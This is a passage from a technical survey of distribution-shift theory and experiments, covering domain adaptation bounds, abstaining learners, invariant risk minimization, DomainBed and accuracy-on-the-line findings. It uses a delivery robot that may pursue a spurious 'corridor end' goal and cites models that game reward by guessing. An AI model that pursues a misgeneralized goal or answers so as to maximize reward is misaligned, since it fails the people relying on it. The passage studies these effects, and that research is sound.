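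The proof compares the trained filter with that best joint filter. Whenever the trained filter misclassifies one of the new user's messages, either the joint filter is also wrong or the two filters disagree. The joint filter is wrong on 3% of the new messages. On the old mail, each filter is wrong on 2% of messages, and they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 4%. On the new mail they disagree at most 30 percentage points more often than that. The trained filter's error rate on the new mail is therefore at most 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.30, which is again 0.37.

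An engineer can estimate the divergence without labels from the target by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more easily it separates them, the larger the divergence. The estimate adds a margin of 4√((2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) to the bound, where d is the VC dimension of H, m is the number of unlabeled inputs from each domain and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For d = 20 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.80 with 10,000 inputs, which is too large to be useful, and about 0.10 with a million. The term λ depends on the correct labels in the target, so in general no amount of unlabeled data is enough to estimate it, and the engineer has to assume that it is small.

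### Two filters with the same error rate

Two filters could each misclassify 37% of the new user's mail. One makes its mistakes at random. The other learned from the old mail that messages containing the word "invoice" are spam, which was nearly always true there. The new user is an accountant, and 37% of her mail is genuine invoices. The second filter blocks all of them and makes no other mistakes.

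Both filters reach the bound exactly. After a few days, though, the accountant could predict every mistake of the invoice filter, but only the overall error rate of the other. The invoice filter shows coherent behaviour based on a spurious cue. A bound on risk cannot distinguish the two filters, because risk is an average of losses and doesn't depend on which inputs the losses come from. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended this kind of analysis to arbitrary loss functions with a measure called discrepancy distance, but risk is still an average whichever loss function the engineer chooses.

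For the robot, the bound provides even less. The desk rule and the corridor-end rule never disagree in the training buildings and always disagree where the desk is halfway along. Half the divergence is therefore 1, the largest value it can have. λ is 0, because the desk rule is perfect in both kinds of building. (Ben-David and colleagues prove their theorem for two labels, but the same steps work for any number of possible actions.)

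| Rule | Error in training buildings | Error with a halfway desk | Bound on that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the desk | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the end of the corridor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the end, but turn in circles if the desk is elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every error rate is at most 1, so the bound is vacuous. The same bound applies to the desk rule, which never fails, so it doesn't imply that the robot will fail, let alone behave randomly.

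The bound becomes informative if only 30% of the buildings in use have a halfway desk. Half the divergence is then 0.30, and each of the three rules has an error of at most 0.30. But the corridor-end rule and the circling rule both have an error of exactly 0.30. So even when the bound is informative, the engineer can't use it to predict whether the robot will carry parcels to the far wall or circle beside the lifts.

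### What no learner can guarantee

The bound applies to a learner that simply fits the source data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that no learner, however sophisticated, can guarantee success from labeled source data and unlabeled target data without assuming that both the divergence and λ are small. This holds even under covariate shift.

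Their first construction drops the assumption that λ is small. It uses a thousand evenly spaced points on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points. H contains the threshold rules, which label everything below some point 1 and everything else 0. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, which contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no point is in both sets and so no point's label can change between them.

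But the correct label might be 0 for all the even points or 1 for all of them, and the learner receives the same data in both cases. Any prediction it makes for an even point is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 1. Its error is therefore at least a half in at least one case, and more data of the same kind cannot help. If the correct label for the even points is 1, no threshold rule does well on both sets of points, and λ is close to 1.

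Another construction keeps λ small but drops the assumption that the divergence is small. Training inputs lie between 0 and 1. Their labels are 1 up to 0.97, 0 from there to 0.99, and 1 again above 0.99. The best threshold rule labels everything above 0.97 as 0 and is wrong on 1% of the training inputs. In use, all inputs lie above 0.99. The rule is right on all of them if their correct label is 0 and wrong on all of them if it is 1.

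An obvious remedy to try is importance weighting, which reweights the training sample to resemble the inputs in use. Mansour and colleagues had proposed a method of this type. Here it gives weight only to training inputs above 0.99, whose label is 1, so it selects a rule that predicts 1 for everything in use. That rule is perfect if the correct label is 1. If the correct label is 0, reweighting replaces a perfect rule with one that is always wrong, which the *Impossibility Theorems* paper calls "an embarrassing failure". Using odd and even points again above 0.99 makes both cases consistent with covariate shift, and λ is at most 0.02 in both. The learner therefore can't tell whether reweighting will produce a perfect rule or one that is always wrong.

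Guessing would also give an error of one half, but these theorems give no reason to expect the learner's behavior to be noisy. As in the oatmeal example, the uncertainty is about which labels are correct, and the learner's rule can be completely deterministic.

Domain adaptation can remain hard even under stronger assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the total data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a small class of rules contains one that makes no errors on the target domain. In some settings, most of that data can be unlabeled, which is often far cheaper to collect.

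### Making the domains look alike

Engineers can estimate the divergence, so many tried to reduce it. They trained networks to map inputs to internal features whose distribution is the same in both domains, while keeping the source error low. One common method trains a second network to identify an input's domain from its features, and trains the first to produce features that make the second fail. If the training succeeds, the first two terms of the bound are small.

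Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that this can make matters worse. In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "output 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both domains. If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the divergence falls to zero. But the correct label is now 1 above ½ in the source and 1 below ½ in the target. Every rule that uses the new features therefore has a source error and a target error that add up to 1, so λ has risen from 0 to 1.

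After this change, a rule that fits the source perfectly is wrong about every target input, so anyone who knew about the problem could fix it by reversing each answer.

The example breaks the assumption that λ stays small when the features change. Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for cases where the two domains have different proportions of each label. Suppose 50% of the source inputs and 90% of the target inputs are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must output "positive" equally often in both. It cannot match both proportions, so its two error rates must add up to at least 0.4. The general theorem is looser but also covers features that match imperfectly. It states that the two error rates add up to at least ½(d_Y − d_Z)², where d_Y is the distance between the label distributions and d_Z is the distance between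 the feature distributions, provided d_Y ≥ d_Z. Both distances are square roots of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. For the 50% and 90% proportions above, with identical feature distributions, this bound is about 0.07.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. In four transfers from one collection to another, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. At about the same time, Johansson and colleagues addressed the problem of inputs that the source never produces. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a bound that directly measures how far the target extends beyond the source.

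### Learners that may abstain

A learner that cannot guarantee correct answers everywhere could decline to answer some questions. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) gave the first guarantees for such learners that hold for any pair of training and test distributions. Their learner receives labeled training inputs and unlabeled test inputs, and returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. With high probability, the sum of the share of training inputs it would refuse to classify and the share of test inputs it classifies wrongly is small.

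Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier in the ordinary way. It then searches for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on nearly all the training data but often disagrees with it on the test data. It refuses every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search. If the robot has learned to go to the end of the corridor, Rejectron would find the desk rule, which matches the learned rule in every training building and differs from it wherever the desk is halfway along. The robot would refuse to deliver in those buildings.

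This guarantee requires the correct labels to stay the same, and the learner must have a batch of test inputs before choosing which to refuse. It also requires more data because, ignoring logarithmic factors, the combined error and refusal rate falls as √(d/n) instead of the usual d/n, where n is the number of training examples. For d = 20 and n = 10,000, that is 0.045 instead of 0.002, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable. The most serious limitation is that nothing limits refusals on test data that differ completely from the training data. The robot never refuses a training building and always refuses one with a halfway desk, so the guarantee holds but buildings with halfway desks get no parcels. The guarantee also doesn't describe what the classifier would have done with the inputs it refused, which is the subject of the dispute about goals.

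Goldwasser and colleagues assume a subroutine that finds the best rule in the class, which may take an impractical amount of time. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gave much faster algorithms for several classes, provided that the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. Their algorithm repeatedly removes regions that contain a far larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs. It also allows for imperfect rules. If η is the largest share of training inputs that the learner may refuse, then its error on the test inputs it accepts is at most

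λ(test) + (λ(train) + e)/η + ε,

where λ(test) and λ(train) are the two errors that make up λ, e is the lowest training error in the class, and ε is a small allowance. With the spam filter's values of 0.03 and 0.02, and e = 0.01, a refusal limit of 10% gives 0.33 plus ε. Raising the limit to 30% brings this down to 0.13 plus ε.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured how abstaining to restore precision reduces the share of requests a system answers. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of a policy set before the change fell to 0.753. Exact importance weights restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. These weights cannot correct for a change in the correct outputs when the input distribution stays the same, because q(x)/p(x) is then 1 everywhere. For a 5% change of this type, recalibrating with fresh labels restored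 precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the share of requests answered. For a 10% change, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

### Certifying a shift as harmless

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner accept or reject the test data as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have low error on the test distribution, however much that distribution differs from the training distribution. The learner must also usually accept if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, so it can't simply always reject.

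One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of the input variables. The learner computes the moments of the unlabeled test inputs, up to some number of variables per product, and rejects if any moment differs noticeably from its value in training. If all of them match, the learner fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the classifier. For suitable classes, matching moments ensure that a polynomial close to the true rule on the training inputs is also close to it on the test inputs.

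The definition allows the learner to reject a harmless shift. When no rule is perfect in both domains, the guaranteed error is a multiple of λ plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Computing time varies greatly with the type of rule. Their algorithm is fast for rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary through the origin. For convex sets, any learner that meets the definition needs time exponential in the number of variables, whereas ordinary learning needs time exponential in only about the square root of that number.

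In November 2026, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a stricter measure for the learner to minimize. For each rule f in the class, take the rate at which the learner's classifier h disagrees with f on the test inputs and subtract the training error of f. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is the largest result for any f. It requires no test labels, and it satisfies

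test error ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ.

To see why, let f be the rule that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of f plus the rate at which h and f disagree on the test inputs. By definition, that rate is at most the training error of f plus the shift multiaccuracy error. The training and test errors of f add up to λ.

In the older approach, a learner first finds the rule with the lowest training error and then measures the shift. Its guarantee equals that training error plus a discrepancy plus λ. Stavropoulos shows that a different training method can make the training error term negligible. If the spam filter's other terms stayed the same, its guarantee would fall from 0.37 to just over 0.35. The new method needs roughly 1/ε² times as much training data and may return a classifier that makes some of its choices at random, and λ still cannot be observed without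 test labels.

The robot example shows why random choices can help. In buildings where the desk is halfway along the corridor, a robot that always goes to the end disagrees every time with the desk rule, which made no errors in training, so its shift multiaccuracy error is 1. A robot that always goes to the desk also scores 1, because it always disagrees with the corridor-end rule. A robot that tosses a fair coin in each building to choose between the two places disagrees with each rule half the time and scores 0.5, the lowest possible score.

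Learning theory supports randomizing here as a hedge for a designer who doesn't know where the parcel belongs. This doesn't imply that a trained robot will behave randomly. Ordinary training minimizes the loss in the training buildings, where both rules lead to the same place, so hedging between them doesn't reduce that loss.

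## 2016 to 2021: invariance theory

Domain adaptation theory usually starts from one source of labeled data. Real training data often come from several, such as different hospitals or years, and engineers tend to pool and shuffle them. A separate branch of theory studies methods that keep the sources apart and look for relations that hold in all of them, since these may also hold in a new source.

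Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen based this search on causes in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015, published in a statistics journal in 2016). Suppose an engineer wants to predict how long the delivery robot takes in each building. Corridor length is a cause of the delivery time and the battery charge used is an effect of it, and both predict the time well. If the manufacturer then fits a motor that runs at the same speed on half the charge, a rule based on charge will underestimate every delivery time, while a rule based on corridor length will work as before. In general, the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same when other variables change, as long as the mechanism producing the outcome does not change. A rule that uses indirect causes, or only some of the direct ones, has no such guarantee.

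To find the causes, Peters and colleagues collect data from several environments, meaning sets of conditions under which the same variables are measured. For each subset of the variables, they test whether one model of the outcome, with the same weights and spread of errors, fits all the environments. They keep only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If their assumptions hold, every variable they keep is very probably a direct cause. The engineer doesn't need to know what differs between the environments, but something must differ. If all the environments are alike and the data follow a joint Gaussian distribution, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method returns no causes. The method still treats the data from each environment as an i.i.d. sample, but it also assumes that the mechanism behind the outcome is the same in every environment.

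### Three variables and two environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted a version for neural networks, where the causes are objects in the world and the inputs are pixels. They introduced it with a small example:

- X₁ is random noise with variance σ²;
- Y is X₁ plus independent noise with variance σ²;
- X₂ is Y plus independent noise with variance 1.

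So X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The value of σ² depends on the environment, and the task is to predict Y.

With one input, the weight that minimizes squared error is the input's covariance with Y divided by the input's variance. For X₁ this is σ²/σ² = 1 in every environment. For X₂ the covariance is 2σ² and the variance is 2σ² + 1, so the weight is σ²/(σ² + ½), which depends on the environment.

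| Inputs used | Best weights when σ² = 10 | Best weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Empirical risk minimization on the pooled data puts nearly all the weight on X₂, which lowers error on the training distribution. When σ² = 10, the rule that uses X₁ alone has a mean squared error of 10, while the best rule that uses both inputs has an error of 0.91.

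Suppose someone now rewires the sensor for X₂ so that it reports −Y plus noise. The rule that uses X₁ alone still has an error of 10. The two-input rule's error rises to about 70, because the rule still gives a weight of 0.909 to an input that now has the wrong sign. When Y is 10, it predicts about −8.6 on average. Its predictions are no more random than before, and an engineer who knew about the rewiring could work out the error in advance.

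Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for learning features of the input from which the same final prediction step works best in every training environment. The practical version multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty depends on how steeply the loss in each environment would change if w moved, so it is positive whenever a different w would suit some environment better.

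In the example, take a rule that predicts a·X₁ + b·X₂. Its penalty is zero in a given environment only if

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

For this to hold at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the bracket and b² must each be zero. Then b is 0, and a is either 0 or 1. The rule with a = 0 does not depend on its inputs and has twice the error of the rule with a = 1, so these two environments are enough to isolate the causal rule if the penalty is sufficiently large.

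Arjovsky and colleagues point out that earlier methods fail on this example. Domain adaptation, which looks for features with similar distributions in every environment, would discard X₁ because its distribution changes. Minimizing the loss in the worst environment still puts a large weight on X₂. Even the test of Peters and colleagues rejects the true cause, because the noise in Y varies between environments.

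### Colored MNIST

In the same paper, Arjovsky and colleagues applied IRM to Colored MNIST, a modified version of a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the images in the test environment.

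| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The network with ordinary training scored 17.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. It relied on colour in an environment where colour indicated the wrong label 90% of the time. Some of its answers may have been noise, since a network that followed colour on 82% of the images and guessed on the rest would also score about 17%. But a score so far below chance requires a consistent link between the input and the wrong answer.

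However, the test set contains the same kinds of images as the training set, such as red sevens and green sevens, in different proportions. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that every distribution shift produces noise, but a doubter can still expect noise from inputs unlike anything in the training data. The task also involves only two colours and two labels, so behaving consistently on it takes very little skill.

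In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculated exactly which rule has the lowest training loss. The labels are +1 and −1. The rule outputs 0.89 when both bits are +1, and −0.31 when shape is +1 and colour is −1. Shape affects only the size of the output and colour alone determines its sign, so the rule is wrong 90% of the time once the colours reverse. Its loss is then 0.985, nearly twice the 0.5 of a rule that always outputs 0.

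*Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom recalls hearing Professor Ghahramani call the i.i.d. assumption "the big lie in machine learning". They also discuss why training picks up spurious cues. These cues are often simpler than the object to be recognised, so a learner with an inductive bias towards simple rules tends to prefer them. It may, for example, treat large green textures as a sign of a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues knew the i.i.d. assumption well and expected systematic mistakes when it failed. Learning the field under this assumption therefore does not always lead people to expect random mistakes, although four authors are too few to show what most researchers expected.

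### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and diverse enough. The theorem requires more than d − r + d/r of them, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features the model extracts. With 1,000 inputs and 10 features, that is more than 1,090 environments. Two were enough in Colored MNIST, and the paper left open which problems need so few.

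Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for the number of training environments IRM needs in classification. In their model, each example has invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. In the linear case, and under mild conditions, IRM recovers the best rule based only on invariant features if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise its best solution also uses environmental features. For example, photographs from five countries would not be enough if the countries differed in ten independent ways. With too few environments, one can combine the environmental features so that the best weight on the combination is the same in every environment. The combination then passes the invariance test and lowers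 the training loss, so IRM's best solution includes it.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a rule that appears invariant during training. It uses only the invariant features near the training examples, but elsewhere behaves like the rule that ordinary training would produce. With ten environments and 100 environmental features, each with a variance of 1, their formula allows such a rule to differ from the best invariant rule on fewer than four training inputs in a million. Training examples typically lie about 10 units from the centre of their own cluster. In a new environment centred 45 units from every training cluster, the constructed rule matches the ordinary one on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, and the ordinary rule did reasonably well in each training environment, the constructed rule is wrong on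 more than 97% of inputs.

The theorem shows that such a rule exists and scores almost perfectly on the IRM objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. The rule has to detect when an input is outside the training region, which makes its description longer, so a learner that prefers short descriptions has some reason to avoid it. Still, like the "saferous" responses of Ebtekar and colleagues, the rule is nearly flawless in training but makes systematic errors elsewhere.

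Kamath and colleagues found a different weakness in the practical version of IRM. In one example of their two-bit task, shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. If the colour match then falls to 10%, the loss is 0.18 for the full version of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version. All three still give the same yes-or-no answers because shape is the stronger cue here, but the practical version's confidence depends most on colour. The problem can persist even with infinitely many environments.

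### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared 14 training methods under equal conditions. The test suite, DomainBed, has seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models.

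With settings chosen by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, empirical risk minimization averaged 66.6% and IRM 65.4%. The best method, CORAL, which aligns the means and covariances of features across domains, reached 67.5%. CORAL's lead was larger, at 1.8 points, with settings chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time, but no method's improvement over empirical risk minimization was statistically significant. Using a bigger network raised the accuracy of empirical risk minimization by 3.7 points, more than any of the special methods did.

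DomainBed includes Colored MNIST, where ordinary training has an average accuracy of 51.5%, about what coin-tossing would give. The accuracies on the three domains are 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%. The 10.0% comes from the domain with reversed colours, and it is exactly what a rule that used only colour would score. All 14 methods scored between 9.8% and 10.5% there, including IRM at 10.2%. The networks made the same mistake almost every time in that domain, although the average and the DomainBed paper's phrase "the capricious behaviour of machine learning systems out-of-distribution" could easily suggest that they produced noise.

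IRM did much better when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using data from the reversed domain, reaching 58.5% accuracy compared with 28.7% for ordinary training. Some settings therefore make IRM rely less on colour, but an engineer who has only data like the training data will not select them, because using colour improves accuracy on that data. Choosing settings by their accuracy on such data relies on the i.i.d. assumption, even if the training method was designed to avoid it.

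More varied training data can help when changing the method does not. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that accuracy on the reversed domain remained far below accuracy elsewhere after adding a training domain where colour matched the label 70% of the time. Adding a domain where colour was mostly reversed instead brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

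Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that their negative result applies only to the settings they tested. They also note that most of the methods can reduce to empirical risk minimization, for example when a penalty is set to zero, so it is not surprising that many do about as well. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that DomainBed starts from pretrained networks, which may leak information about the supposedly unseen domain.

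### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Plain empirical risk minimization has remained hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls its effectiveness "a persistent puzzle" and cites a 2025 result in which a better-tuned version, ERM++, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

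Some newer papers do report methods that beat empirical risk minimization. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports doing so on all of DomainBed's real image collections, but it chose settings using data from the test domain, a practice that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept as valid benchmarking. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (June 2026) reports accuracies of 83.8% for empirical risk minimization, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method.

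*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) kept most of the network frozen so that differences between methods would come from their training objectives. Ordinary training and IRM both scored 62.2% on PACS and were within half a point of each other on two other collections. The paper's own causal method gained 2.1 to 4.2 points on average. As of late 2026, some methods may improve modestly on ordinary training, but IRM itself has shown no general advantage on natural images.

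The conditions under which invariant training works are also clearer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ways it can fail, including too few environments, environment labels that do not expose the relevant mechanism, and features that are invariant only because they contain no useful information. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, varies the strength of the spurious cues across its training environments because the method cannot work otherwise. The underlying idea still has support outside engineering, as in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), which uses the example with X₁, Y and X₂ in a philosophical argument that invariance is a guide to how the data came about.

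### From predictions to goals

IRM would not help the delivery robot, because the desk rule and the corridor-end rule succeed equally in every training building, however the engineer groups the buildings into environments. Suppose instead that the desk is not at the end of the corridor in 10% of the buildings in one city and 20% in another. The corridor-end rule now fails in some training buildings, while the desk rule fails in none, so ordinary training already favours the desk rule. The students in the dialogue say more generally that when a rule makes no errors in any environment, low training error is a sensible guide to finding it. An invariance penalty is most useful when the right cue is unreliable in training, as shape was in Colored MNIST because of the flipped labels.

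Even with ideal environments, the theory describes which predictor would keep working if certain mechanisms changed, but not which one a network will learn. In Colored MNIST, researchers found out what networks learned by training and testing them. In the worked examples, the alternative to the invariant rule is a specific rule based on an effect of the outcome or on some other spurious cue.

The theory also concerns predictions, and predicting reward correctly does not determine which goal a robot pursues. Let Y be the robot's reward. Putting the parcel on the desk causes the reward, while reaching the end of the corridor only accompanies it. A network trained on suitably varied buildings could learn an invariant predictor of reward and correctly predict none for a parcel left by the far wall. But the robot's policy chooses its actions, and the robot could still drive to the far wall if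 training had tied those choices to the end of the corridor. Arjovsky and colleagues briefly suggest treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments, so that a policy would rely on the parts of its behaviour that reliably lead to reward. They prove nothing about policies, and theorems connecting an agent's success under distribution shift with the causal model it has learned began to appear only in 2024.

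## 2017 to 2023: how trained networks behaved on shifted data

The theorems leave open how a trained network behaves outside its training distribution, but researchers can measure this. By 2023, many of them expected deep networks to behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs and often to be wrong with high confidence. Kang and colleagues called this the "prevailing belief in machine learning" and cited experiments rather than learning theory to support it. One had found that modern networks are overconfident, and another had produced images that people cannot recognize but that networks label with high confidence. At least part of the expectation therefore came from observed failures, which is some evidence against attributing all of it to the i.i.d. assumption.

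### Drift towards a constant

Kang and colleagues themselves found something more orderly. As inputs moved further from the training data, a network's predictions became more alike and drifted towards one value. This value was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that gives the lowest average loss on the training data if the network has to ignore its input:

f* = the f that minimizes (ℓ(f, y₁) + … + ℓ(f, y_N)) / N.

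With squared error, the constant is the average of the training outputs. If the delivery robot's training runs took 2, 4 and 9 minutes, a network that predicts delivery times would move towards 5 minutes. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the constant is the share of each class in the training data. A network trained on photographs of 70% cats and 30% dogs would move towards "70% cat, 30% dog" whatever a new photograph shows.

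The experiments covered eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions and product reviews, with three loss functions and two families of network. Kang and colleagues scored the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to tell new inputs from training inputs. They then measured the distance between each prediction and the constant prediction. With ten equally common classes, this distance is ln 10, or about 2.3, when the network is certain of one class, and 0 when it gives each class 10%. They measured the distance for every input before averaging. This order matters because confident random guesses would average to 10% per class, even though the distance for each guess would be near 2.3.

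The distance fell as the shift grew, fairly consistently across datasets and losses. But there is no general figure for how far a network will drift, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet tell when to rely on the trend. Their evidence from text is weaker than the rest. To amplify the shift, they kept only misclassified product reviews, and a classifier is probably less confident about those even without a shift.

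Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds fixed numbers called biases and applies a simple function. To explain their result, Kang and colleagues argued that after training, the weights respond strongly only to a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks the signal, and later layers shrink it further. The output then comes mainly from the biases, which don't depend on the input. The output they calculated for a signal of zero in a late layer closely matched the optimal constant.

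The signal does not always shrink. It grew for adversarial images, which are altered specifically to fool the network. It also grew when a network that estimates age from photographs of faces received images with stray bright and dark pixels, and its age estimates rose with the number of stray pixels. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, it was still applying its rule for age to images in which uneven texture did not indicate wrinkles.

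Some networks instead extrapolate in a straight line. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits small networks to x² for x between −3 and 3. The output of such a network consists of straight segments, and the last segment continues beyond the data. If that segment follows the slope of the curve at x = 3, the network makes a large but systematic error at x = 10, where it outputs 51 and the right answer is 100.

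A follow-up on language models, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), found that the default answer depends on the last stage of training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on quiz questions. On questions beyond its knowledge, the model drifted towards the answers it had seen for other such questions. If those answers were half B and half C, it divided its predictions between B and C.

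Rewards could also determine a model's default behavior on unfamiliar questions. Under one scheme, a right answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. Guessing at random among four options then averaged −1.75 points, which was better than abstaining, and the model increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining carried no penalty, it increasingly abstained. The experiment therefore produced random answers to unfamiliar questions only when the reward made guessing the best choice.

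Models also do not always become less confident on unfamiliar data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a model through training and found that the version most accurate on out-of-distribution data had one of the worst perplexity scores, because the model's confidence had risen. Perplexity is high when a model gives the correct answers little probability. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that higher accuracy on familiar data did not consistently make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect.

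### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a rising straight line once they rescaled both axes with the probit function, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. Networks that produced noise on shifted data would instead have scored at chance level there, however well they did on the training distribution. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

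| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs of the same ten categories | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A newly collected version of the test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
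| CIFAR-10 photographs | The test photographs with Gaussian noise added | 0.44 |

Accuracy usually fell under the shift, but by a predictable amount. In detailed tests on CIFAR-10, training for longer, changing the network's size or using only 1% of the data moved a model along the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data, but not off it. The bounds of domain adaptation theory do not predict this, since they only limit the gap between the two accuracies.

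Miller and colleagues showed how a line can arise in a simple case. Two classes form two clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and it also displaces them along a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one that a linear classifier uses, so the displacement hardly matters. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit function, the result is

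Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before it).

For α = 0.7 and γ = 1, accuracy of 95% drops to 87.5%, and accuracy of 85% drops to 76.6%. The approximation can fail if an adversary who knows the classifier picks the direction. A shift that reverses a spurious cue is also not random in the required sense, because it acts on something the classifier learned to use.

The pattern did not hold for images of breast tissue. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals in their training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

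Later work found more exceptions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argued that most benchmarks show a linear relationship between the two accuracies because their shifts do not make spurious cues misleading. They derived the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on such cues, and the linear relationship disappears under those conditions. Pooling test data can also produce the relationship. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found coherent subsets of the test data in standard benchmarks where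 it does not hold.

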